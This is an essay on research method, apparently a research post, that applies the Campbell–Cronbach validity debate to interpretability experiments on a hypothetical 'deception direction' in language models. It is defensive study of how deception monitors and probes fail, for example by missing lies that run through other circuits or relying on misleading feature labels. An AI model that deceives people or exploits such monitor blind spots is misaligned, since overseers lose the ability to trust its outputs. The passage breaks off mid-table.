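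Cronbach can accept that a map of a non-causal relationship is useless, but he rejects the assumption, implied by the word "indispensable", that the causal answer for one experiment is valuable enough to justify sacrificing relevance. He also denies that a researcher can get a meaningful causal answer from one experiment alone. In his view, researchers identify a cause gradually, over a programme of studies that narrows down its essential features.

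Campbell answered in 1986 with the label "local molar causal validity", which accepts most of Cronbach's description. Shadish and colleagues illustrate "molar" with psychotherapy. A client assigned to therapy is exposed to the therapist's words, the framed degrees on the wall, the payment arrangements and the physical condition of the room. If clients improve, something in that package helped, but the experiment alone doesn't identify what.

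Campbell still thought applied scientists should start by asking whether a complex package made a real difference in one application, at one place and time. He called that question "the starting point for the other validity questions". He also thought the answer isn't trivial, because somebody designed the package from theories and hunches, and an effect in the expected direction tentatively supports them. Those theories can then guide a prediction about the next case, even in a place the researcher hasn't sampled.

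How strongly an effect supports a theory depends on what else could have caused it. If a team expects steering with *d* to make the model lie, and false statements increase, that supports the team's theory of *d*. It also supports the theory that adding any large vector at layer 20 makes the model worse at trivia.

Shadish and colleagues separately answer the claim that one case can't establish a cause by pointing out that courts regularly establish causes from single cases. To convict someone of a killing, a court needs evidence that the defendant's actions came before the death and were related to it, that other causes are implausible, and that the victim would otherwise have lived. The defendant may never have been on trial before, and courts often exclude any criminal record. Shadish and colleagues also cite the physicist George Darwin, who thought scientists should occasionally try something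 completely crazy, like playing the trumpet to tulips every morning for a month. No theory connects trumpets and tulips, but if the tulips did something odd, a researcher would still need to work out whether the trumpet caused it.

These examples show that single-case causal knowledge is possible, but do less to show that it is valuable. A court cares about a past event for its own sake, because it has to decide whether this defendant is guilty. A school board or a safety team cares about a past experiment almost entirely because of what it implies for next year. Persson and Wallin argue, more modestly, that a local causal fact is at least one instance that a general claim has to get right. That is true, but it only shows that internal validity contributes to external validity, and gives no reason to rank internal validity higher.

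### Can replication replace internal validity?

Cronbach treated the reliability of a causal conclusion as part of reproducibility. Shadish and colleagues answer that researchers can replicate a wrong causal conclusion. If the same confounding factor is present in every study, each one can produce the same misleading result.

The running example has a possible confounder of this sort, an instruction that raises *d* and separately produces the lie. Suppose a team reads *d* without steering and gives even odds to "*d* causes the lies" and "the instruction causes both". If every new batch of prompts contains the same kind of instruction, the correlation is equally likely to reappear under either hypothesis, so a hundred successful replications would not change the odds.

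Now suppose the team varies the instructions, so that the correlation has a 90% chance of reappearing if *d* is the cause and a 50% chance if the instruction is. Each independent success multiplies the odds that *d* is the cause by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and five in a row raise them to about 19 to 1. So replication across varied settings can be good causal evidence, and Cronbach was right to value it. But it works here because the team varied the instructions, and to do that it had to recognize them as a possible cause.

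Shadish and colleagues make much the same point about Cronbach's remark that "suitable controls" can reduce these doubts. To recognise a suitable control, a researcher needs a list of the other things that could have produced the result, such as outside events or participants getting older. Campbell's internal validity supplies that list. Their argument is stronger than Cronbach's on this issue, because a programme of studies still has to establish the cause, even if it spreads that work over many experiments.

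### What do policymakers want?

Cronbach's second objection is about who sets the standard of proof. Scientists are traditionally cautious about inferring causes. From his own experience, Cronbach thought that many people who shape policy tolerate more doubt than scholars do about whether a relationship is causal, and care more about where it applies. In Cook and Shadish's words, he considered Campbell's preference for internal validity "parochial". He thought that less rigorous studies could still support reasonable causal inferences if they were timely and representative.

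This contradicts the premise that a map is of little use while the cause is in doubt. If a map is worth *V* when the relationship is causal and nothing otherwise, and the relationship is causal with probability *p*, then the map's expected value is *pV*. That may be too little to justify the work of making the map, but it isn't zero, and it can be large well before scientists would call the causal question settled.

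The same goes for acting on the result. Suppose a teaching programme gains 10 units per pupil if it works and loses 2 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that it works, the expected gain is 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/6. If a useless programme would displace something good, so that the loss is 40 instead of 2, *p* has to exceed 0.8. There is therefore no single level of causal confidence that a user must reach before relevance starts to matter.

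Delay has drawbacks too. Shadish and colleagues quote a 1999 letter to the *New York Times* about the economist Alan Krueger, who wanted to postpone changes in education policy until the research was nearly certain. The letter writer replied that waiting is itself a value judgement in favour of the status quo.

Campbell and Stanley recognized this. In their example, a school principal choosing between an old textbook and a revised one can err by keeping the worse book or by switching for no benefit. They suggest treating the choice as a problem in decision theory, with explicit losses and probabilities for each error. But they worry that a principal without research evidence will count the money and the complaints from parents and neglect the harm from poorer teaching, which is harder to see.

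The best-known reply to Cronbach is a 1987 account of what federal users of research want, by Eleanor Chelimsky, who directed programme evaluation at the US General Accounting Office. Cook and Shadish call it an "empirical refutation" of Cronbach's picture at the federal level, but add that nobody had yet done the same research on state or local government, where Cronbach might be right. That seems plausible, since the critics whom Shadish and colleagues discuss say that people who run local services rarely want a late verdict on a whole programme and would rather have continuous feedback on the parts of their work they can easily change.

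Chelimsky's evidence answers a factual claim about what federal officials want, but it can't show that they are right to want it. The calculation above doesn't depend on their preferences. If officials demanded certainty about causes when *p* = 0.5 was enough to justify acting, they would be making a mistake.

Another reply is that researchers can tolerate causal uncertainty for too long. Writing in 2002, Shadish and colleagues note that the effects of school vouchers were still unclear thirty years after they were first proposed. James Comer's School Development Program was about as old, and its effects were almost as unclear. Henry Levin's accelerated schools had run for fifteen years with no experiments. Shadish and colleagues agree that researchers can experiment too early, but they think delays like these are probably worse. They warn that a field with no strong experiments risks drawing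 broad conclusions about a causal link that nobody can depend on, unless other explanations are clearly implausible.

Shadish and colleagues also separate internal validity from scientific caution in general. Critics often object to the convention of accepting a result only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. They reply that only statistical tradition requires that threshold. A school board in a hurry could use a looser one and still randomise.

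### What survives on the narrow reading

By 2002, Campbell and his collaborators had given up any general ranking of the types of validity. Their book denies that internal validity is the *sine qua non* of all research, but gives it "a special (but not inviolate) place" in research on causes.

The book distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of the old slogan. The weak sense is that there is no point in running an experiment without caring whether the treatment made a difference, because experiments exist to answer that question. This is close to a tautology, and Cook and Campbell had admitted in 1979 that their justification was circular. The weak sense also applies only to researchers who want to know whether one thing causes another. Someone who wants to know how well a programme is being delivered, or what it costs, may do better with a survey.

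The strong sense concerns how much of an experiment's budget should go to internal validity when the money could buy a larger sample, more sites or better measures. Shadish and colleagues give no fixed answer, and say that each type of validity should get priority at some point in a programme of research. They do think that even researchers with other priorities are unlikely to let spending on internal validity fall below some acceptable minimum. This is much weaker than ranking internal validity first, because a team could meet the minimum and spend the rest of its budget on external validity.

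Reading internal validity as narrowly as Campbell meant it strengthens his premise that a researcher can answer the causal question first. A team can find out whether adding 8*d* changed a grader's verdicts without knowing what *d* represents or how any other model behaves. But the narrow reading also strengthens Cronbach's complaint, because the team still won't know either of those things once it has the answer. The team would learn more by establishing Guala's richer version, but it would probably need outside knowledge to do that, which weakens the case for putting that version first.

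The argument still supports a conditional requirement. If a team's case for a conclusion about deployment depends on a causal claim about an experiment, that claim has to be probable enough to support the conclusion. Repeating the experiment with the same confounder won't make it probable enough. How probable it has to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. The requirement doesn't apply to a team that has tested the deployed model directly, and it doesn't determine which test to run first.

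Campbell and Cronbach were arguing about experiments on people, where even the narrow causal claim is hard to establish. Participants drop out, groups differ in ways nobody measured, and news between the first and second tests can affect the results. They would have had much less to argue about if the claim had been easy to establish.

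## Internal validity when the experiment is run inside a network

The narrow causal claim is usually easy to establish inside a neural network. Most of Campbell's threats to internal validity exist because nobody can both teach and not teach the same pupil. These threats include differences between groups (selection), outside events (history) and pupils growing older or more tired (maturation).

A researcher can run the same prompt through a network with and without the edit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out that a network has no randomness of its own for a given input and edit. Time and outside events don't change the model between the two runs, and no subjects drop out of the study.

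Repeating a whole experiment is less exact. When Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, reran one of their GPT-2 experiments on a different graphics processor, some scores changed by as much as 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the changes to the numerical routines that search for a direction to edit, which gave different results on the new hardware. Once a team has chosen a direction, though, the comparison between two runs is close to perfect.

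So the narrow claim about what an edit did is about as secure as an empirical causal claim can be. But interpretability researchers usually want to know whether the value of *d* in ordinary, unedited runs causes the model to lie in those runs. This is also a question of internal validity. Researchers can edit activations to answer it, but the results can mislead them because the edited model may do things that the unedited model never does.

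One could instead classify some of these failures as problems of construct validity, since the team manipulated one thing and made a claim about another. Either way, rerunning the same prompt doesn't fix them.

### Activations that no input produces

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and on every real input the pair lies within 5 units of the origin. One input gives (5, 0) and another gives (0, 5). A researcher who copies the first number from the first run into the second run gets (5, 5), which is about 7.1 units from the origin, so no real input produces it.

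In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example to prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually push activations outside their natural region. They extend the proof to regions of almost any shape, except boxes aligned with the coordinates. They also examine three popular methods: adding the difference between two averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between runs. With each method, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. In some published experiments, researchers go much further and multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

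This doesn't make the results wrong. Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless if no later computation responds to the unnatural part of the edit, and pernicious if it switches on computation that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. They stress that the harm depends on the claim. A team needs to care how the edit works if it claims that "*d* is how this model lies", but not if it claims only that "we can make this model lie by adding 8*d*". If the activation along *d* never rises above 3 in ordinary runs, the lies produced by adding 8*d* may have little to do with the ones the model tells unprompted.

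### Choosing a value for "removed"

Ablation has a less obvious version of this problem, since removing a component means setting it to some other value. Suppose the activation along *d* averages 6 in honest runs and 10 in lying runs. Subtracting the component along *d* sets the activation to 0, which is further from the honest average than the lying average is. If the model then lies less, it may have stopped deceiving, or later layers may malfunction on a value they have never received. Setting the activation to the overall mean of 8 avoids that but leaves it halfway between honest and lying. Resampling, which copies the value from a randomly chosen run, keeps it realistic but will sometimes put a lying value back.

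These choices change results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines a well-known GPT-2 circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, whose scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. One version of the circuit, specified by its connections and not just its components, had a median score well over 100%, which, taken literally, means the circuit did the task better than the whole model.

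Some findings hold when the reference value changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran their experiments with zero ablation, repeated them with mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions. A team can do the same for *d* with little extra work. But if the results disagree, the team can't tell from the experiment which reference value was right.

### Components that compensate

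Removing a component can also change what the others do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between tokens) made another layer compensate. They were surprised to see this in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop.

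*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. It compares a head's direct contribution to the model's score for a token with the drop in that score when the researchers ablate the head. If a head contributes 2 points and the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was imperfect. It appeared even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention layers to compensate for them.

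A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, because backup components may compensate when it is removed. Ablating components one at a time is also a poor way to find these backups, which may do nothing until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on GPT-2 by scoring how well different rankings of heads pick out the backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the reference value. A ranking that also accounted for what happens when other components are missing scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

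It isn't feasible to check every combination of attention heads. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and checking pairs may not be enough because a backup head may have its own backup.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values and returns *x*:

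hidden values = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third) = *x*

Only the third value carries the input through to the output. The first copies the input, but nothing downstream uses it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

One direction in the hidden space points equally along the first and second values. With an input of 3, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3), and with an input of 7 they are (7, 0, 7). Patching from the second run into the first along this direction gives (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 7, even though the patch left the third value unchanged. The output changed because the difference in the first value, which is disconnected from the output, activated the dormant second value.

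A probe would also have been misleading, because the value along this direction is *x*/√2, which tracks the input perfectly. A direction can therefore pass both of the usual tests, prediction and patching, even when the network does not use it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. They trained a search procedure to find a direction in one layer that would push the model towards the wrong name. On their scale, 0% means the patch changed nothing and 100% means it eliminated the model's average preference for the right name.

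| What they patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

If the layer carried the information along that direction, patching the whole layer should have changed the model's output in the same way. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself, shouldn't have removed most of the effect. When the same check was run on a different direction, in the running total that all the layers read from and write to, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

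Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between real and illusory is artificial in the three-value network, because rotating the hidden values swaps the two. They think this objection is weaker in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues, who developed one of the search methods in question, gave another reply. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports their argument that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model, which may be all they need. This is a good answer for a team that only wants to steer the model, but it is less reassuring for the team with the monitor. In the small network, the reading is accurate only because the first value happens to copy the input, and further training could change that value without affecting the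 output.

To study how often edits succeed in practice by activating dormant pathways, Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off again to see which successful edits had depended on them.

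On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", checking whether the edited activations looked natural was worse than guessing at catching these cases. Edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that worked properly. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while edits that work properly often need to be larger.

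Their own test restricts each downstream unit to the range it covers in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. It did much worse on the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Refined versions helped only in some cases.

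Search procedures were especially prone to the problem. When Liu and Chen trained one on models with planted pathways of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of its successes on the he-or-she task came mainly through those pathways. The procedure searches for whatever changes the answer, and the planted pathways were easier to use than the model's own.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods seemed to depend on out-of-range activity. The exception was a search that Liu and Chen barred from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. The same check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases when units went out of range, but at most 2.6% when they didn't. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that push units out of range, but almost no evidence against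 those that keep units in range.

This is mildly reassuring for the team with *d*. They computed it as the difference between two averages and didn't select it for its power to change the answer, so it is less likely to work through a hidden pathway. A direction found by optimising for lies would need much more checking.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers usually summarise these experiments with two scores, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. A component or set of components *S* is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour.

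Li and Subramani score necessity by comparing the removal of *S* with the removal of a random set of components of the same size and type. Applied to lying, their formula is

necessity = (lie rate without random set − lie rate without *S*) / lie rate of intact model

For sufficiency, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a formula for how much of a behaviour a patch restores. Here the team copies *S* from lying runs into honest ones:

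sufficiency = (lie rate after patch − honest lie rate) / (lying-run lie rate − honest lie rate)

Suppose the model lies on 80% of prompts under a deceptive instruction and on 10% under an honest one. Under the deceptive instruction, removing *S* lowers the lie rate to 30%, and removing a random set lowers it to 70%. Necessity is (0.70 − 0.30)/0.80 = 0.5. Without the random-set comparison, it would be (0.80 − 0.30)/0.80 = 0.625, but some of that drop is damage from removing anything. If patching *S* into the honest runs raises the lie rate to 66%, sufficiency is (0.66 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.8.

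The scores can come apart completely. Suppose components A and B are both active in lying runs and both inactive in honest ones.

| The model lies if | Patching A into an honest run | Removing A from a lying run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is active | It lies (sufficiency 1) | It still lies, because of B (necessity 0) |
| A and B are both active | It stays honest, because B is inactive (sufficiency 0) | It stops lying (necessity 1) |

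In the top row B gets the same scores as A, so a team that patched only A would be wrong to claim it had found *the* lying mechanism. To catch such cases, Joshi and colleagues recommend both adding the component and removing it.

Testing in both directions helps, but a component with perfect scores may not be the only one. If A passes a signal to C and C produces the lie, A and C each score 1 on both tests.

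A high necessity score doesn't show that a component is specific to a behaviour either. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and removed each circuit in turn. When the circuits consisted of whole components, removing a task's own circuit hurt accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but different examples of the same task mostly used different neurons. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

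For the team with *d*, the equivalent check is whether removing *d* also makes the model worse at arithmetic or translation. If it does, the drop in lying could be a side effect of general damage.

### Many circuits that fit the same evidence

In Li and Subramani's experiments, two methods of finding circuits often gave different results for the same task. On average, the two methods' component circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. One method may have been worse, but the results could also differ because several circuits can pass the same test perfectly.

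Méloux and colleagues showed this in networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

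Researchers took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in a network where the intermediate steps might be happening. They tested each match by swapping activations between runs to see whether the network responded as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements, so the test didn't single out one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

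These counts probably overstate the problem. Two circuits that differ by a single unimportant connection count as two, and XOR has only four input combinations, so even a perfect score on it is a weak test. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should have to show why.

If a network contains several sufficient circuits, finding one is a correct result, and the only mistake is to call it the only one. A monitor that covers only that circuit could miss lies that go through another. Incompatible interpretations of the same circuit are a different problem, because at most one can be correct and the experiment hasn't determined which.

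### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims with a ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to *d*, its three rungs are:

1. **Association.** Is *d* higher when the model lies?
2. **Intervention.** Does changing *d* change how often the model lies?
3. **Counterfactual.** On this particular prompt, where the model lied, would it have told the truth if *d* had been lower?

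Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Probes give evidence about associations, the first rung, while steering, ablation and patching give evidence about the effects of interventions, the second. Joshi and colleagues put claims of necessity and uniqueness on the third rung, along with other counterfactual claims, and they regard most counterfactual claims about models as very hard to verify.

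That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. Unlike a pupil's childhood, a prompt can be rerun with *d* set to 0 to see how the answer changes. The difficulty comes when a claim doesn't specify which activations to change or what to hold fixed, as in "If the model hadn't wanted to deceive, it would have told the truth." Different choices may then give different answers. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching answers a counterfactual as an open problem.

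They also ran a pilot study of how well the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers matched the evidence. For each claim, a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, recorded the rung that the method could reach and the rung that the wording implied. In 53.5% of the claims with valid scores, the wording could be read as implying a higher rung than the method could reach. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because the paper described a patching result as showing what a component "encodes" or as identifying "the circuit". About 12% of all the claims were two rungs too high. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

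The exact figure isn't very reliable. When seven language models repeated the classification, the share of claims they flagged ranged from 34% to 66%. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, flagged 42% with a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in its original session. Agreement on how strong the wording was reached 0.56, where 1 is perfect, and missed the target of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Humans checked only 43 of the claims.

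The study's result also depends heavily on what words like "encodes" are taken to mean. Its coding rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but the paper's checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. The rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that were flagged only for conventional phrasing, the share flagged fell to 47%. They rightly warn against citing the study as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. It does show that readers can easily infer a stronger causal claim than the experiment supports.

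Lin and Liu want papers to state their identification assumptions. For patching, these include that the patched components account for every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one. A large patching effect can't confirm either assumption, since a dormant pathway could have produced the effect.

In their first audit, a single coder assessed ten papers. Six partly discussed such assumptions and four did not discuss them at all. None included a test that could have shown its assumptions to be false, though three reported some sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good score as causal support without stating what would justify doing so, and another three partly did. The other two distinguished a good score from causal support, and both were about how such scores can mislead.

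The second audit, of 30 papers, adds less evidence than its size suggests. Its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, but the coders could not have seen such a section in an abstract. They agreed on how far the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

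One difference between methods was encouraging. All six papers on sparse autoencoders made the substitution, but under the stricter rule only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu attribute this difference to the literature on patching illusions. If they are right, researchers became more careful about a threat to internal validity after seeing a concrete example of it.

### How this changes the case for internal validity first

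Campbell ranked internal validity above external validity for designs that can't protect both. A steering experiment rarely forces that choice, because protecting internal validity in the narrow sense takes only one extra run per prompt, without the edit. A team has no excuse for leaving out that run, but it doesn't need to spend much of its budget on this part of the problem.

A test that takes little effort should not always go first. Under the rule from the previous section, the causal test should go first if its effort divided by the chance that a claim fails it is lower than the same ratio for the other test. Suppose steering takes 1 unit of effort and a test in realistic conversations takes 10. If half of all claims fail the realistic test, its ratio is 10/0.5 = 20. If almost any large edit changes the model's answers, only 5% of claims will fail the steering test, and its ratio is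 1/0.05 = 20. The ratios are equal, so running the steering test first saves nothing, even though it takes a tenth of the effort. A harder version, in which *d* has to produce more lies than random directions of the same length, would eliminate more bad claims and so should go earlier.

Campbell thought that researchers could hope to settle the causal question within an experiment, but never the question of how far the result extends. This contrast mostly disappears for the broader claim that the model's own *d* produces its lies, because researchers may never settle the causal question either. They can rule out particular backups, dormant pathways and alternative circuits, but there may always be others they haven't thought of, and the best available tests miss some of the ones that researchers planted themselves.

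Campbell's argument also depends on being able to answer the causal question without knowing where else the relationship holds. But Makelov and colleagues define a dormant direction relative to a particular set of inputs, and Liu and Chen took their natural ranges from the same templated prompts they edited. A pathway that is inactive on trivia questions may be active in a business negotiation. The team therefore has to decide which inputs count as ordinary before it can say whether an edit used the model's ordinary mechanism. For a monitor, those are the inputs the model will receive in deployment.

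## The case for construct validity first

A team could run a flawless steering experiment on *d* and still have no good reason to call it a deception direction. On the construct-first view, the team should define deception before running the experiment. "*d* makes the model deceive" is a causal claim, and without a definition of deception, nobody can tell which results would show that the claim is false.

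### Why define before testing?

The argument has four steps:

1. A causal claim names a cause and an effect.
2. A test supports the claim only if it could have come out against it.
3. If researchers choose the names to fit whatever they find, no result could have come out against the claim.
4. So they have to define the cause and the effect before they test the claim.

Suppose the team steers with *d* without first deciding what to expect. If the model states falsehoods, the team calls *d* the deception direction. If the model becomes vague, the team calls it the concealment direction. If the model adopts a persona, the team can call *d* the persona direction, or call it the deception direction by counting a persona as a kind of deception. The team chose each name to fit the result, so the fit is not evidence that the name is correct. Shadish and colleagues describe a similar problem with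 testing theories "made of clay rather than granite", which researchers can rescue from bad data by adding new conditions.

In 1976, Kruglanski and Kroy, and separately Gadenne, made the stronger objection that Campbell's internal validity requires high construct validity for both the cause and the effect. Kruglanski and Kroy argued that the events in an experiment have meaning only as members of a general category, so a researcher can't draw a purely specific conclusion from them. On this view, science is about constructs, and learning only that something caused something else is worthless.

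The name of a cause also determines what to compare it with. Shadish and colleagues give the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that causes intellectual disability unless infants start a special diet within weeks of birth. A doctor could call the cause a defective gene, a missing enzyme or the wrong diet, and each implies something different about what would have happened otherwise. If the team says that an intention to deceive causes the lies, it needs a comparison with runs where the model has no such intention. Runs without an instruction to deceive are the right comparison if the team names the instruction as the cause, but the model may still intend to deceive in those runs.

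Kruglanski and Kroy would want an accurate name before any causal conclusion. The four-step argument requires only a definition precise enough for a result to contradict it, even if that definition later turns out to be wrong.

### A test that almost any network can pass

Interpretability has an unusually clear example of a claim that no result could count against. Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

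The test uses the kind of swap that Méloux and colleagues used for XOR, applied to the place where the network stores whether the left pair matches. If the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, the answer is no. Copying in the stored value from a run where the left pair doesn't match should change the answer to yes. The network's score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

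It is hard to find where a network stores a value, because a single neuron rarely stores one by itself. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They assign some of those numbers to "the left pair matches", swap them between runs, and reverse the map to get activations that the network can use. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which here means rotating or reflecting the activations, but the method's definition doesn't require this.

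Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, a researcher can match any algorithm for a task to any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can line up with the layers of the network.
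- The network solves the task.

Roughly, each input produces distinct activations in every layer. A complicated enough map can therefore distinguish the inputs involved in a swap and set the network's activations to ones that produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. In a small network with random weights, flexible maps scored over 80%, while an algorithm that failed to match scored around 50%. Sutter and colleagues then tried language models. In a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned this. Flexible maps still matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were random.

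A random network doesn't store the order of the names for later use in any interesting sense. The label "order of the names" was applied to whatever numbers the map had learned to produce. This is the problem in step 3. Swapping activations is a causal test, and it didn't detect the problem.

Two of the results suggest ways to make the test meaningful. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. A researcher can therefore decide beforehand how a network may store a value, as the construct-first argument recommends. But flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, so a researcher can instead search freely and then test whatever turns up on new inputs.

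The theorem doesn't directly threaten *d*, because reading a single direction is about as simple as a linear map can be. But by looking for a direction, the team has already limited what counts as storing deception. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled reason why networks must store concepts linearly, so a team that finds no direction can't conclude that the model has no concept of deception.

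### Good explanations of random networks

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem in a more ordinary form, because researchers usually find features before naming them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how informative such names are. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

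Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe each one from the text that activated it. They then marked words in new passages and asked that model to judge, from the description alone, whether the marks were in the right places. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

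The control suggests why random networks do so well. Even with random weights, a network gives the word "papers" the same starting activations each time, so a feature can respond to "papers" without any learning. One of the random features did, and was correctly described as doing so. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept and was using it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these broad features still had good descriptions. Features in random models mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may capture a lot about trained models, but that a high average explanation score doesn't show that they do.

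*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features but missed almost all the rare ones, which is worrying for anyone looking for a feature that is active only when a model deceives.

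Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while forcing part of each autoencoder to stay random or nearly random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for explanations, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether researchers could use the features to make precise edits to the model. So even a successful edit was weak evidence that an autoencoder had found the model's own features. However, one of the baselines was less random than "nearly random" suggests, because it let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector.

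The same caution applies to older methods that predict a word's properties from its activations. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained such a predictor on lists of properties that people associate with words. When they replaced each word's correct category with a random one, so that a dog might be listed as a vehicle, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They also describe shuffled properties as highly predictable, but this seems exaggerated, since shuffled properties scored 0.10 on the same dataset.

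Bad labels can mislead a safety team. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined a public set of autoencoder features while models lied in a game that rewarded lying. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive. Of the features expected to activate, only the one labeled "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably. A monitor built on the features with the most promising labels would have missed most of those lies.

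### Which kind of deception?

A label can also be too broad. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instruction pair affected a probe far more than anything else they varied. They then asked whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They took 16 kinds from a 1991 classification of human deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. For each kind, they had a language model write a pair of honest and dishonest instructions, and trained a probe on the pair.

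The performance measure was the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Probe | Average AUC on ten datasets |
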